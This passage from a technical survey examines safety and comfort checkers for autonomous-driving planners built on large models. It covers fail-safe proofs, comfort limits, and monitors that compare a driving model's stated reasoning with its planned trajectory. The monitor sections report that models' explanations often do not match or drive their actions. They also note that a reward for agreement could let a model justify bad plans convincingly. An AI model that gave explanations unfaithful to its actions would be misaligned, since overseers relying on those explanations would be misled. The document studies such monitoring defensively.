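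*SanDRA* models the ego vehicle as a point that can accelerate at up to 6 m/s² along the road and 4 m/s² across it. The point can move straight sideways from a standstill, unlike a car, which has to roll forwards to steer. In a narrow gap behind a parked lorry, the point might escape into the next lane where the car would hit the lorry. Accelerating at both limits at once would require 7.2 m/s² of grip, which is available on dry asphalt but not on wet, according to the earlier table.

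More detailed models can also miss the real movement. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) used a model with steering and measured how often the computed set contained the vehicle's actual path. The rate was 92% with the longest look-ahead and the smallest starting sets, which allow for the least uncertainty about where the vehicle is. The best rate was about 99%.

The system still has to find a trajectory within the remaining states and confirm that the car can follow it. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let the car execute only trajectories that have passed such a test, which includes limits on steering, acceleration and jerk. To allow for small deviations from the planned path, the checker can enlarge the obstacles or compute the set of positions around the path that the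 car might reach.

*SanDRA* offers this route when it passes the reachable sets to a trajectory planner, as in the junction case. The gap remains when the controller executes the named actions directly. The closed-loop tests converted the accepted pairs into the highway simulator's commands, such as "lane left", so their collision-free runs are experimental evidence and do not demonstrate the full proof.

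### The fail-safe plan as part of the proof

Even a trajectory that the car can follow is verified only up to the horizon. To keep the car safe after that, Pek and Althoff attach a fail-safe trajectory to each plan. This trajectory must avoid collisions for every permitted movement of other traffic and end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

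In the running example, the car ahead could stop as close as 54.1 m away. The ego vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the brakes respond at once, it can therefore hold its speed for another 4 m, or 0.2 seconds, before it must brake. A checker can accept a plan that holds speed for 0.2 seconds and then brakes, even though it would reject holding speed for three seconds.

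The proof that the car stays safe is by induction: it shows that the first step is safe and that each safe step leads to another. The car starts at a standstill and moves off only with a verified plan that includes a fail-safe ending. In each later cycle, it looks for a new verified plan and switches to it if it finds one. Otherwise, it continues with the old plan, including its fail-safe ending. That ending is still valid because the checker tested it against every movement of other traffic that the assumptions allow.

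The checker also has to recognise safe end states without counting unsafe ones as safe. Pek and Althoff use an underapproximation, a smaller set whose members are all safe. It contains states from which the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead, and states from which it can swerve into the next lane in time. To swerve 3.5 m sideways at 4 m/s² with a steering delay of 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle in the example would need a gap of about 19 m. This is much less than it needs for braking, but the next lane must stay clear under every permitted movement of other traffic.

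Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW 7 Series, sometimes with random steering and acceleration inputs. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, the car executed only safe trajectories in recorded urban scenarios, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. Neither test used a large model, but both suggest that the method can work with a very poor planner, which is consistent with the proof.

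*SanDRA* takes its fail-safe concept from *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on making automated vehicles comply with traffic rules, but *SanDRA*'s closed-loop tests did not meet the conditions of the proof. The cars often started too close together instead of in a verified safe state. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvre, so the team used its "slower" command with stronger braking, which nobody had verified for the situation. In the version with most-likely paths and traffic rules, one of the 90 runs still ended in a collision. The team explains that such a fallback can fail when the car already has no safe action available.

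## Comfort limits and how they are applied

A plan can avoid every collision and still jolt the passengers or make them carsick. A checker can detect such plans without predicting other traffic, because it needs only the car's own trajectory to calculate how sharply the car speeds up, slows down and turns. Deciding how to respond to such a plan is harder, since a car sometimes has to brake uncomfortably hard to stay safe.

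### From waypoints to jerk

Comfort tests limit jerk and the car's acceleration along the road (longitudinal) and across it (lateral). They also limit yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading turns in radians per second, and yaw acceleration, which is how fast the yaw rate changes.

*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) calculates lateral acceleration by multiplying the ego vehicle's speed by its yaw rate. It calculates speed from the change in position between successive waypoints, longitudinal acceleration from the change in speed, and jerk from the change in that acceleration, dividing each change by the time step. The table shows this for a plan in which the ego vehicle starts at 20 m/s and brakes.

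| Time | Position | Speed over the last step | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | | | |
| 0.5 s | 10.0 m | 20 m/s | | |
| 1.0 s | 19.5 m | 19 m/s | −2 m/s² | |
| 1.5 s | 28.0 m | 17 m/s | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s³ |
| 2.0 s | 35.5 m | 15 m/s | −4 m/s² | 0 m/s³ |

Calculating jerk takes at least four waypoints, so a short plan with waypoints widely spaced in time provides little information about it. Shortening the time between waypoints makes the calculation more sensitive to position errors. When waypoints are 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 1.4 mm in one of them can change the jerk by about 4 m/s³.

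Software therefore smooths the values, for example by fitting a curve to a window of successive points and taking its slope. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driving benchmark nuPlan uses windows of 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk. The paper also found that Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, had copied nuPlan's limits but not its calculation. Bench2Drive's window was only seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, so more noise got through. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made every turn look 57 times as fast. As a result, a moving car almost always failed the test. A checker that reuses a comfort limit also needs the matching smoothing and units.

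### Where the limits come from

The software guide *nuplan-devkit* (patk, 2023) lists nuPlan's limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk, all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

A drive counts as comfortable only if it stays within all of these limits throughout. The developers chose the values by examining recorded drives by expert drivers, so the limits describe how such people drive rather than what passengers find pleasant. The grip check is still needed, because lateral acceleration at the limit of 4.89 m/s² would use practically all the grip of wet asphalt given in the earlier table.

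NAVSIM, a later benchmark, uses the same limits. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) reports that human drivers score 99.9 out of 100 for comfort. This is weak support for the limits, because NAVSIM takes its recordings from the nuPlan dataset, and people who drive much like the experts will stay within limits drawn from expert driving.

Other researchers set much lower limits on jerk. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes a limit of 0.9 m/s³ from an earlier study of comfortable rides. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), also citing earlier work, calls longitudinal jerk comfortable up to 1 m/s³, acceptable up to 2 m/s³ and unsafe beyond that. A plan with a jerk of 3 m/s³ would pass nuPlan's test but exceed the limits in both papers.

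The international standard ISO 2631-1 describes how to measure whole-body vibration and relate it to comfort, health and motion sickness. Much of the vibration in a car comes from the road surface and the engine, which a driving plan does not include, so a checker cannot calculate it in advance. ISO 15622, on adaptive cruise control, limits how strongly and how abruptly the system may brake or accelerate. UN Regulation No. 79 limits the lateral acceleration and jerk that certain automatic steering functions may cause. Both of these sets of limits apply to particular systems, and compliance does not require asking passengers for their opinion.

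| Source | What it covers | Made for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan and NAVSIM | Acceleration, jerk and turning; longitudinal jerk up to 4.13 m/s³ | Scoring planners | Recorded expert driving |
| *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* | Jerk up to 0.9 m/s³ | Scoring trajectories | Earlier study of comfortable rides |
| *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* | Jerk up to 1 m/s³ (comfortable) or 2 m/s³ (acceptable) | Analysing drivers in a simulator | Earlier research |
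| ISO 2631-1 | Measurement of vibration | Judging its effects on people | Research on human responses |
| ISO 15622 | Automatic braking and acceleration | Adaptive cruise control | Performance requirement |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | Lateral acceleration and jerk | Approving steering systems | Legal requirement |

Research on passengers supports the choice of quantities to limit more than the exact limits. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite work by de Winkel and others, who linked discomfort to acceleration and jerk and found that it also depends on the direction of motion. nuPlan's jerk limits are the same for braking and speeding up, so they cannot reflect any difference in discomfort between the two. Neither nuPlan's guide nor the NAVSIM supplement describes comparing the limits with passengers' ratings.

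Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe three comfort profiles that Bae and others defined based on what people tolerate. The strictest uses data from public transport on when standing passengers lose their balance. The normal profile uses thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive one uses the extremes of observed human driving. Each profile's limits fall within those of the next, so a plan that meets the strictest profile also meets the other two.

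### Consistency between successive plans

A car usually replaces its plan before completing it, so a series of smooth plans can still produce an uncomfortable ride. Suppose one plan brakes gently at 1 m/s², the next speeds up at 1 m/s² and the third brakes again. Each has zero jerk when tested alone, but the passengers rock back and forth. A large model could cause this if it produces different plans for nearly identical scenes.

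NAVSIM's second version has two tests for the problem. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes one of them, "history comfort", which joins the plan to the car's recorded motion and tests them together, exposing any jolt when the new plan takes over. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version of this test for the Autoware driving software that includes the previous 1.5 seconds of recorded motion and applies nuPlan's limits to the whole sequence.

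The other test, "extended comfort", compares two successive plans over the period that both cover. The root-mean-square difference between the plans must not exceed 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate or 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration.

This test is strict enough to fail a new plan that brakes at a steady 1 m/s² when the previous plan held speed, because the accelerations differ by 1 m/s² throughout. That would be a false alarm if a pedestrian had just stepped into the road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) specifies that the test compares the magnitudes of the accelerations, so it would miss a switch from steady braking at 2 m/s² to steady acceleration at 2 m/s².

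The benchmark does not count a history-comfort failure if the human driver in the recording failed the same test, which helps in scenes where hard braking was necessary. A runtime checker has no human drive to compare with, so it needs another way to recognise such scenes. One option is to apply the consistency test only while the list of hazards stays the same.

### Hard rejection

A checker can reject every plan that exceeds a comfort limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead remove uncomfortable commands from the options a learned planner can choose. They argue that planners trained in simulators without such limits look safer than they are, because they avoid collisions by making abrupt last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. With the restricted options, comfort violations stayed below 1% in tests on recorded traffic and a slalom course. The tests used small learned planners,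 not large models.

The same study also tested a simpler method, which reduces an excessive command to the nearest permitted value. The smallest permitted turning radius grows with the square of the speed. With a lateral acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s², it is 20 m at 10 m/s and 82 m at 20 m/s. At higher speeds, the method therefore reduces many different steering commands to the same turn. If a checker used this method, the shallower turn could also lead into an obstacle that the original plan avoided, so the checker would have to repeat its collision tests on the altered plan.

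### Weighted scores and driving styles

Comfort can also be one part of a score. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes nuPlan's closed-loop score, in which comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16. Failing the comfort test lowers the score by at most 12.5 points out of 100, while a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian for which the planner is at fault reduces it to zero.

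*LimSim++*, a simulation platform for large models, rates lateral and longitudinal acceleration and jerk against reference values for a cautious, normal or aggressive driving style, then averages the four ratings into a comfort score. The same braking can therefore score well for an aggressive style and badly for a cautious one. Averaging can hide a severe jolt, because a drive with three perfect ratings and one of zero still gets 0.75.

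The platform then combines the comfort, efficiency and safety ratings in a weighted sum and multiplies it by 0.6 for each collision. If the weights add up to 1, a drive with one collision and otherwise perfect ratings scores 0.6, more than a collision-free drive with a weighted sum of 0.55. This may be tolerable when scoring completed drives, but a checker that used the score to choose between plans could select a plan with a collision over one without.

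Driving styles are nevertheless a practical way to offer personal settings. A large model could interpret "my grandmother is in the back" as a request for the cautious profile, and the checker would load the matching limits. The model should only be able to select from fixed profiles, because a model that sets its own limits can loosen them considerably, as with the on-board controller described earlier. The passenger's choice should not change the safety distances.

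A comfort score alone is a poor measure of driving quality. On NAVSIM's difficult scenes, a simple program that drove straight ahead at constant speed scored 100 for comfort but only 68.6 for avoiding collisions. In the running example, the plan to hold 20 m/s behind the slower car leads to a crash, but it is perfectly comfortable until then because it has no acceleration or jerk.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the comfort scores of eight planners on Bench2Drive mostly reflected how long each had stood still, with a correlation of 0.97, because a stationary car counts as comfortable. They corrected errors in the calculation and scored comfort per section of road instead of per second, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. This reversed the order of the two planners that use language models, as SimLingo's score fell from 31.7 to 25.9 and Orion's rose from 14.8 to 76.0. Since both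 use a language model, the team suspects that ride comfort depends more on the component that turns the model's output into a trajectory, but two planners are too few to confirm this.

### Comfort as a tie-breaker

In the third approach, comfort only affects the choice between plans that have already passed the safety tests. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that works this way for a learned planner that produces many candidate trajectories. The selector rejects trajectories that the car cannot follow, that hit a stationary obstacle or that have too short a time to collision (TTC), then ranks the rest by safety, efficiency and comfort.

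Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, also call comfort a "secondary tiebreaker" in their system, which chooses between a learned and a rule-based planner. Comfort actually has a small weight in the system's overall score, so a large difference in comfort can outweigh a small difference in progress. A separate check removes plans with a predicted collision before scoring, however comfortable they are.

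Comfort can serve as a tie-breaker only when there are at least two acceptable plans. If a large model returns a single plan, the checker could request several versions of the same manoeuvre, or have the path generator produce gentler and firmer ones. Otherwise, the checker can only record that the plan is uncomfortable and let it through.

### When the safe plan is uncomfortable

In the running example, the 40 m gap is shorter than the RSS distance, so the ego vehicle has to be braking at 4 m/s² or more by the end of its 0.5-second reaction time. If it starts from a steady speed, the mean jerk is

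4 / 0.5 = 8 m/s³

This jerk is nearly twice nuPlan's longitudinal limit of 4.13 m/s³, although the deceleration is just within the limit of 4.05 m/s². A checker that rejected every plan whose unsmoothed jerk exceeded the limit would reject the braking. It would also reject the plan to hold speed, because the gap is too short, and no plan would be left.

Whether the same braking passes can depend on the smoothing and on the car's earlier acceleration, and a safety response should not depend on such details. A curve fitted over 1.5 seconds, with the half-second change in the middle, gives a jerk of only about 3.9 m/s³, so the braking would narrowly pass. If the car had been accelerating at 2 m/s² just before, the jerk would be 5.8 m/s³ and the plan would fail. Braking at 6 m/s² would exceed the acceleration limit, however gradually it began.

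Keeping to the comfort limit can also make a collision more severe in an emergency. Suppose both cars start braking at the same moment, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. If the ego vehicle's braking builds up to 4 m/s² within half a second, it hits the stationary car at about 10 km/h. If it limits its jerk to 4.13 m/s³, it takes 0.97 seconds to reach the same braking and hits the car at 24 km/h. With a limit of 0.9 m/s³, it would need 4.4 seconds and 76 m to reach 4 m/s², but it would hit the car ahead before then, because that car would have stopped only 54 m from where the ego vehicle began braking.

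The checker should therefore apply the safety tests first, then use comfort to choose among the plans that pass. If only one plan passes, the car should execute it even if it is uncomfortable. The fallback should also be exempt from the comfort limits, as *SanDRA* exempts its fail-safe plan from the rule against abrupt braking.

Le Large and colleagues found that both of the planners they combined braked at 4.05 m/s² in an emergency, which is nuPlan's comfort limit. They raised the deceleration to 8 m/s² for their own emergency stop. At 20 m/s, this shortens the braking distance from 49 m to 25 m if the road has enough grip.

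Benchmarks can penalise correct emergency braking too. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons, partly because many of the benchmark's scenarios call for hard braking or a sharp swerve. The score's limits are based on ordinary driving, so a planner that reacts correctly in these scenarios exceeds them.

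But hard braking can endanger the traffic behind, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose another car follows the ego vehicle at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at 36 km/h. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind can stop in time. Under RSS, the driver behind would be to blame for the collision for following too closely, but people in both cars could still be hurt.

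nuPlan's collision score does not count this danger against the planner. It leaves out crashes in which a moving vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, and its TTC test normally ignores vehicles behind as well. The comfort limits are then one of the few parts of the score that discourage needless hard braking. A checker that dropped them altogether could brake sharply at every false alarm, like the TTC brake that made LMDrive stop and restart.

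The priority rule should therefore lift the comfort limits only as far as the danger requires. If braking at 3 m/s² passes every safety test, there is no reason to brake at 8 m/s². The checker can also avoid much of the conflict by acting earlier. If the ego vehicle had begun to slow at 2 m/s² when the gap was 55 m, it would have matched the other car's speed after 2.5 seconds, with 49 m still between them. The gap would have stayed above the RSS distance, and the passengers would have felt only mild braking.

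## Comparing the plan with the model's stated reasoning

Suppose the route turns right at an empty junction and the model plans a smooth left turn. The car would stay on the road, stay clear of other road users and keep within every comfort limit, so the plan passes all the physical tests. It may also satisfy formal traffic rules, because turning left is legal there. A plan to brake gently for a pedestrian who does not exist can pass the same tests.

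To catch such errors, a checker needs to know what the car was supposed to do. It can get this from the navigation command or from the model itself, since many vision-language-action models output a short explanation of their decision, called a chain of thought, along with the trajectory. If the explanation says "turn right" and the trajectory goes left, at least one of the two is wrong.

### How "Drive the Thoughts" compares text and trajectory

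In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this comparison on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that writes a brief explanation and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. They ran it in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives and collected 150 pairs, each with an explanation and a trajectory, chosen for variety.

They first assessed the texts without looking at the trajectories. A text counted as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason fitted the manoeuvre. Only 100 of the 150 texts passed. In 43 of the 50 failures, the model described something that the images did not support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

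Among the 100 pairs with a reliable text, annotators found 26 in which the trajectory did not carry out the described manoeuvre. The team then built three monitors to find these mismatches automatically:

- The rule-based monitor uses a list of 200 phrases to turn the text into standard action labels. It derives labels from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature, then compares the two sets.
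- The waypoint monitor gives the text and the waypoints to a second model, called the judge. The judge rates the match from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

The lane data matter most on bends. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated reasoning was that the car should nudge left around a rubbish bin. The trajectory did move the car left relative to the lane, from 0.96 m right of its centre to 0.54 m left of it. But the road bent right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, which looks like a contradiction without the lane data. With Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, the waypoint monitor raised a false alarm and the lane-aware monitor did not.

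In the table, a false alarm is an alarm about a pair that the annotators considered consistent, whether or not the plan was safe.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Waypoint | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
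| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The evidence given to the judge model mattered more than the model's size. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better overall with lane data than Claude Opus 5.5 without it.

### Mismatches and unsafe plans

The annotators also labelled each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Of the 26 mismatched plans, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). If mismatches were unrelated to safety, a split this uneven would occur in about 1 in 1,000 samples. However, the same person did most of the labelling for both consistency and safety, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

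Most mismatches were harmless. With Claude Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, 7 for unsafe plans and 18 for safe ones. A simple monitor that checked for road users within the next two seconds of travel found 4 of the 9 unsafe plans and raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe the simple monitor as only a reference point, and they did not test their monitors against RSS or reachability analysis.

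They also picked 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, all with reliable texts. Ten of the plans did not match their texts. The lane-aware monitor raised an alarm for 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge.

All these figures exclude the 50 pairs with unreliable texts, which contained 8 of the collection's 17 unsafe plans. A car on the road has no annotators to screen out unreliable texts, so the monitor could perform much worse there. The test was also offline, so no alarm changed how the car drove.

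Developers can make the monitor more selective. When the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm only at the lowest rating, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Developers can also require two alarms in a row, which with Qwen3.5-4B raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

### The semantic monitor in "Causal Scene Narration"

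Li and colleagues, whose TTC brake made LMDrive drive worse, also tested a monitor that uses two rules to compare the trajectory with the navigation command. The monitor does not use the model's own explanation, so an unreliable explanation cannot affect its results.

The direction rule applies when the route calls for a turn and the car has not yet entered the junction. It takes the last planned waypoint, which lies x metres to the side and y metres ahead, and calculates the angle

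θ = arctan(x / y)

For a left turn, the waypoint must lie more than 20 degrees to the left. A waypoint 10 m ahead and 2 m to the left is at 11 degrees and fails, while one 4 m to the left is at 22 degrees and passes. The rule does not apply inside the junction, because by then the car has turned part of the way and the rest of its path looks nearly straight.

The progress rule requires the car to exceed 0.1 m/s within about 1.5 seconds whenever the throttle is above 20%. This can detect a car pushing against an obstacle, but it would miss a car waiting for an imaginary pedestrian, because that car is not applying the throttle. If a plan breaks either rule, the simulator's rule-based driver takes over for at least a second.

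The team tested the monitor on the same routes as the TTC brake. One version of LMDrive also received the paper's main contribution, a rewritten input text that connects the instruction to the hazards, such as "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian".

| Version of LMDrive | Driving score without monitor | Driving score with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.54 | 34.10 |
| Fine-tuned | 32.49 | 33.17 |
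| Fine-tuned, with rewritten input text | 40.45 | 35.74 |

The two gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The monitor made the best-performing version drive worse, but its two rules did not cause the drop, since neither fired in 96 logged runs. The monitor's software also always limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of their maximum. Li and colleagues conclude that the steering limit cut short the sharper evasive manoeuvres that LMDrive attempted with the better input text.

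That explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without the limits. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two scores also overlap slightly (36.7 to 44.2 and 34.4 to 37.1). Whatever caused the drop, the test cannot show how many wrong turns a direction check would catch, because the rules never fired.

### Why agreement proves little

A text and a trajectory can agree and both be wrong. If the model misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian, it may write "stop for the pedestrian" and plan a matching stop. The comparison misses this error because the text and the plan share the same faulty perception, just as a checker that uses the planner's object list misses a pedestrian who isn't on it. In the hazardous scenes that Yu and colleagues selected, 5 of the 15 unsafe plans matched their texts.

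The text may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes systems that produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features but don't use the text to produce the trajectory. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that a model trained without camera images planned about as well as one trained with images and written reasoning.

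*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) measures the text's influence directly by editing the explanations of four models while keeping the images the same. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text changed the trajectory only about 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning.

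Studies of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree on whether its reasoning text affects its actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence, even when the inserted texts called for actions as different as emergency braking and hard acceleration. Yu and colleagues cite another study, *VLADriveBench*, which concluded that the text does affect what the model does.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction that each model stated with the side on which its trajectory ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA on one dataset, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance. They did not account for the shape of the lane, so their method would count the trajectory around the rubbish bin as a contradiction. The true match rate may therefore be higher.

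### A mismatch as a warning

The comparison may be useful even if the text did not cause the trajectory. If the two conflict over the same manoeuvre, at least one must be wrong, and that alone may be a reason for caution. The 27% and 3% rates of unsafe plans support this argument, but measurements on another model, MindDrive, show where it fails.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compared MindDrive's stated speed decisions with its planned trajectories, using a simple rule that assigns a decision to any three-second trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 m/s counts as "stop". Otherwise, a drop in speed of more than 1 m/s counts as "slow down", a rise of more than 1 m/s counts as "accelerate", and anything else counts as "keep speed".

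The decision and the trajectory differed on 83.5% of frames. In one simulated run, MindDrive repeatedly stated a slow or moderate speed while its trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. A mismatch alarm would have been right in that run, but an alarm that sounds on five out of six frames doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

On recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the text and the trajectory with what an expert driver did. When the text and trajectory conflicted, the text was wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory in 13%. A checker that rejected the trajectory at every mismatch would therefore mostly discard the better output. A mismatch is a useful warning against a plan only if mismatches are fairly rare and the text is usually right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the annotators made sure the text was usually right by removing unreliable texts.

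Training can make mismatches rarer. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on several possible decisions for each scene, each paired with a trajectory that carries it out. This reduced mismatches to 1.8% of frames in a ten-route test. The model's driving score on the full benchmark was 78.50. MindDrive's was 73.24 when the team ran it on the same type of graphics card, and 78.04 in its published results. Driving therefore improved modestly at most, even though mismatches became much rarer.

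Even a plan that matches the model's stated reasoning may not predict what the car does next, because the model keeps replacing the plan. The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames.

Some training methods reward agreement between a model's plan and its explanation, regardless of whether either is correct. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that a model earns when its explanation makes it more confident in its trajectory. A model could earn this reward with a convincing explanation for a bad plan. Such training may remove mismatches that would have exposed an error.

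### A second language model as judge

A language model can compare free text with a trajectory, which a fixed list of phrases does poorly, but it is usually slow. The car in *Drive the Thoughts* receives a new plan ten times a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs 3.75 seconds per check, so it could test about one plan in 38, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 75 m during each check. Jev 1.14 is almost fast enough because it returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs.

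A larger model may be faster or slower than a small one, because response time also depends on the hardware and the length of the answer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measured median response times of 4.36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 4.69 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.89 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models were choosing a recovery action, not judging whether a plan matched its stated reasoning. The system's own software verified a candidate trajectory in 12 milliseconds.

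*Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) works around the delay by having a language model in the cloud choose among predicted futures before the car needs the decision. The model's answer came about three seconds too late with one-second forecasts, but just in time with four-second forecasts. A rule-based check then tests whether the chosen forecast is still valid. Qiu and Schotten attribute the system's safety benefit to this check.

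Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Drive the Thoughts*, all four judges with lane data accepted the same two unsafe plans, which matched their accompanying texts, so a majority vote would have accepted them too.

Judges can also make the same mistake because they lack the same information. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote "keep distance" and planned to speed up slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s. The annotators considered this consistent and safe, but Qwen3.5-4B raised an alarm both with and without lane data, because it interpreted the acceleration as closing the gap to the car ahead. Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can misread mild acceleration in the same way. Neither judge received the distance to the car ahead, and a third judge with the same data would also have to guess. If the monitor had that distance, a simple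 rule could check whether the gap was shrinking, without any judge.

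## What the vehicle does after a rejection

After the checker rejects a plan, the car can switch to another plan that the model has already produced, send the model the reason for the rejection and request a new plan, change the rejected plan just enough to make it pass, or execute a fallback. Large models often take seconds to respond, so a car that requests a new plan needs something safe to do while it waits.

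### Choosing among several candidates

Many large models write a trajectory piece by piece and pick the most likely next piece each time, a method called greedy decoding. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can miss better plans that the same model would sometimes produce if it chose with some randomness. Suppose a car is waiting at a stop sign, and for each half-second the model gives waiting a probability of 80% and moving off 20%. Greedy decoding picks waiting every time, so the plan is to stand still for five seconds, although the model's probabilities imply an 89% chance of starting within that time.

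Their method, called sample-and-verify, leaves the model unchanged and works in three steps:

1. The model produces its greedy plan and 16 random alternatives.
2. A small neural network scores all 17. It uses each plan's speed, acceleration and jerk, its similarity to the other plans, its probability under the model, the car's recent motion and the navigation command.
3. The best alternative replaces the greedy plan only if its score is higher by a set margin.

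The table covers recorded scenes in which the car was standing still. A failed start is a plan that kept the car stopped when human raters preferred to move off (82 scenes), and a false start is the reverse (22 scenes).

| Large model | Failed starts, greedy | Failed starts, sample-and-verify | False starts, greedy | False starts, sample-and-verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (2B) | 84% | 17% | 5% | 32% |
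| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 41% | 21% | 14% | 36% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (10B) | 43% | 30% | 9% | 27% |

False starts rose for all three models, and moving off at the wrong moment is usually the more dangerous error. The scoring network has no information about other road users. It was trained to score plans higher when they are closer to what the recorded driver did, which improves the selected plan on average. It cannot block an unsafe plan, and would still select one of the 17 if all of them led into a pedestrian.

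A checker can run its safety tests on all the candidates and choose only among those that pass. However, the candidates share the model's errors, so if the model has missed the pedestrian, many of them may steer the vehicle into her. Producing 16 extra plans also takes more computing power, although the model can generate them in parallel.

He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, use the word "verifier" for a small neural network that adjusts plans and never rejects one outright. It receives the plan, four camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and the navigation command. One part of the network estimates how likely it is that the plan needs improvement. If the estimate exceeds 0.75, another part supplies a direction in which to shift the waypoints:

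new plan = old plan + 0.5 × direction

The network learns this direction as a vector of total length one. If its output has that length, no waypoint moves by more than half a metre. A shift that small can move the car further from parked vehicles, but it cannot turn a plan to drive on into a plan to stop. In training, a plan counted as needing improvement if it scored below the average human driver on the NAVSIM benchmark, so the 0.75 is not a safety limit.

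He and colleagues added DriveVer to four planners. The last two in the table are large models. Each cell gives the NAVSIM score before and after, and higher is better.

| Planner | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
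| ELF-VLA | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |

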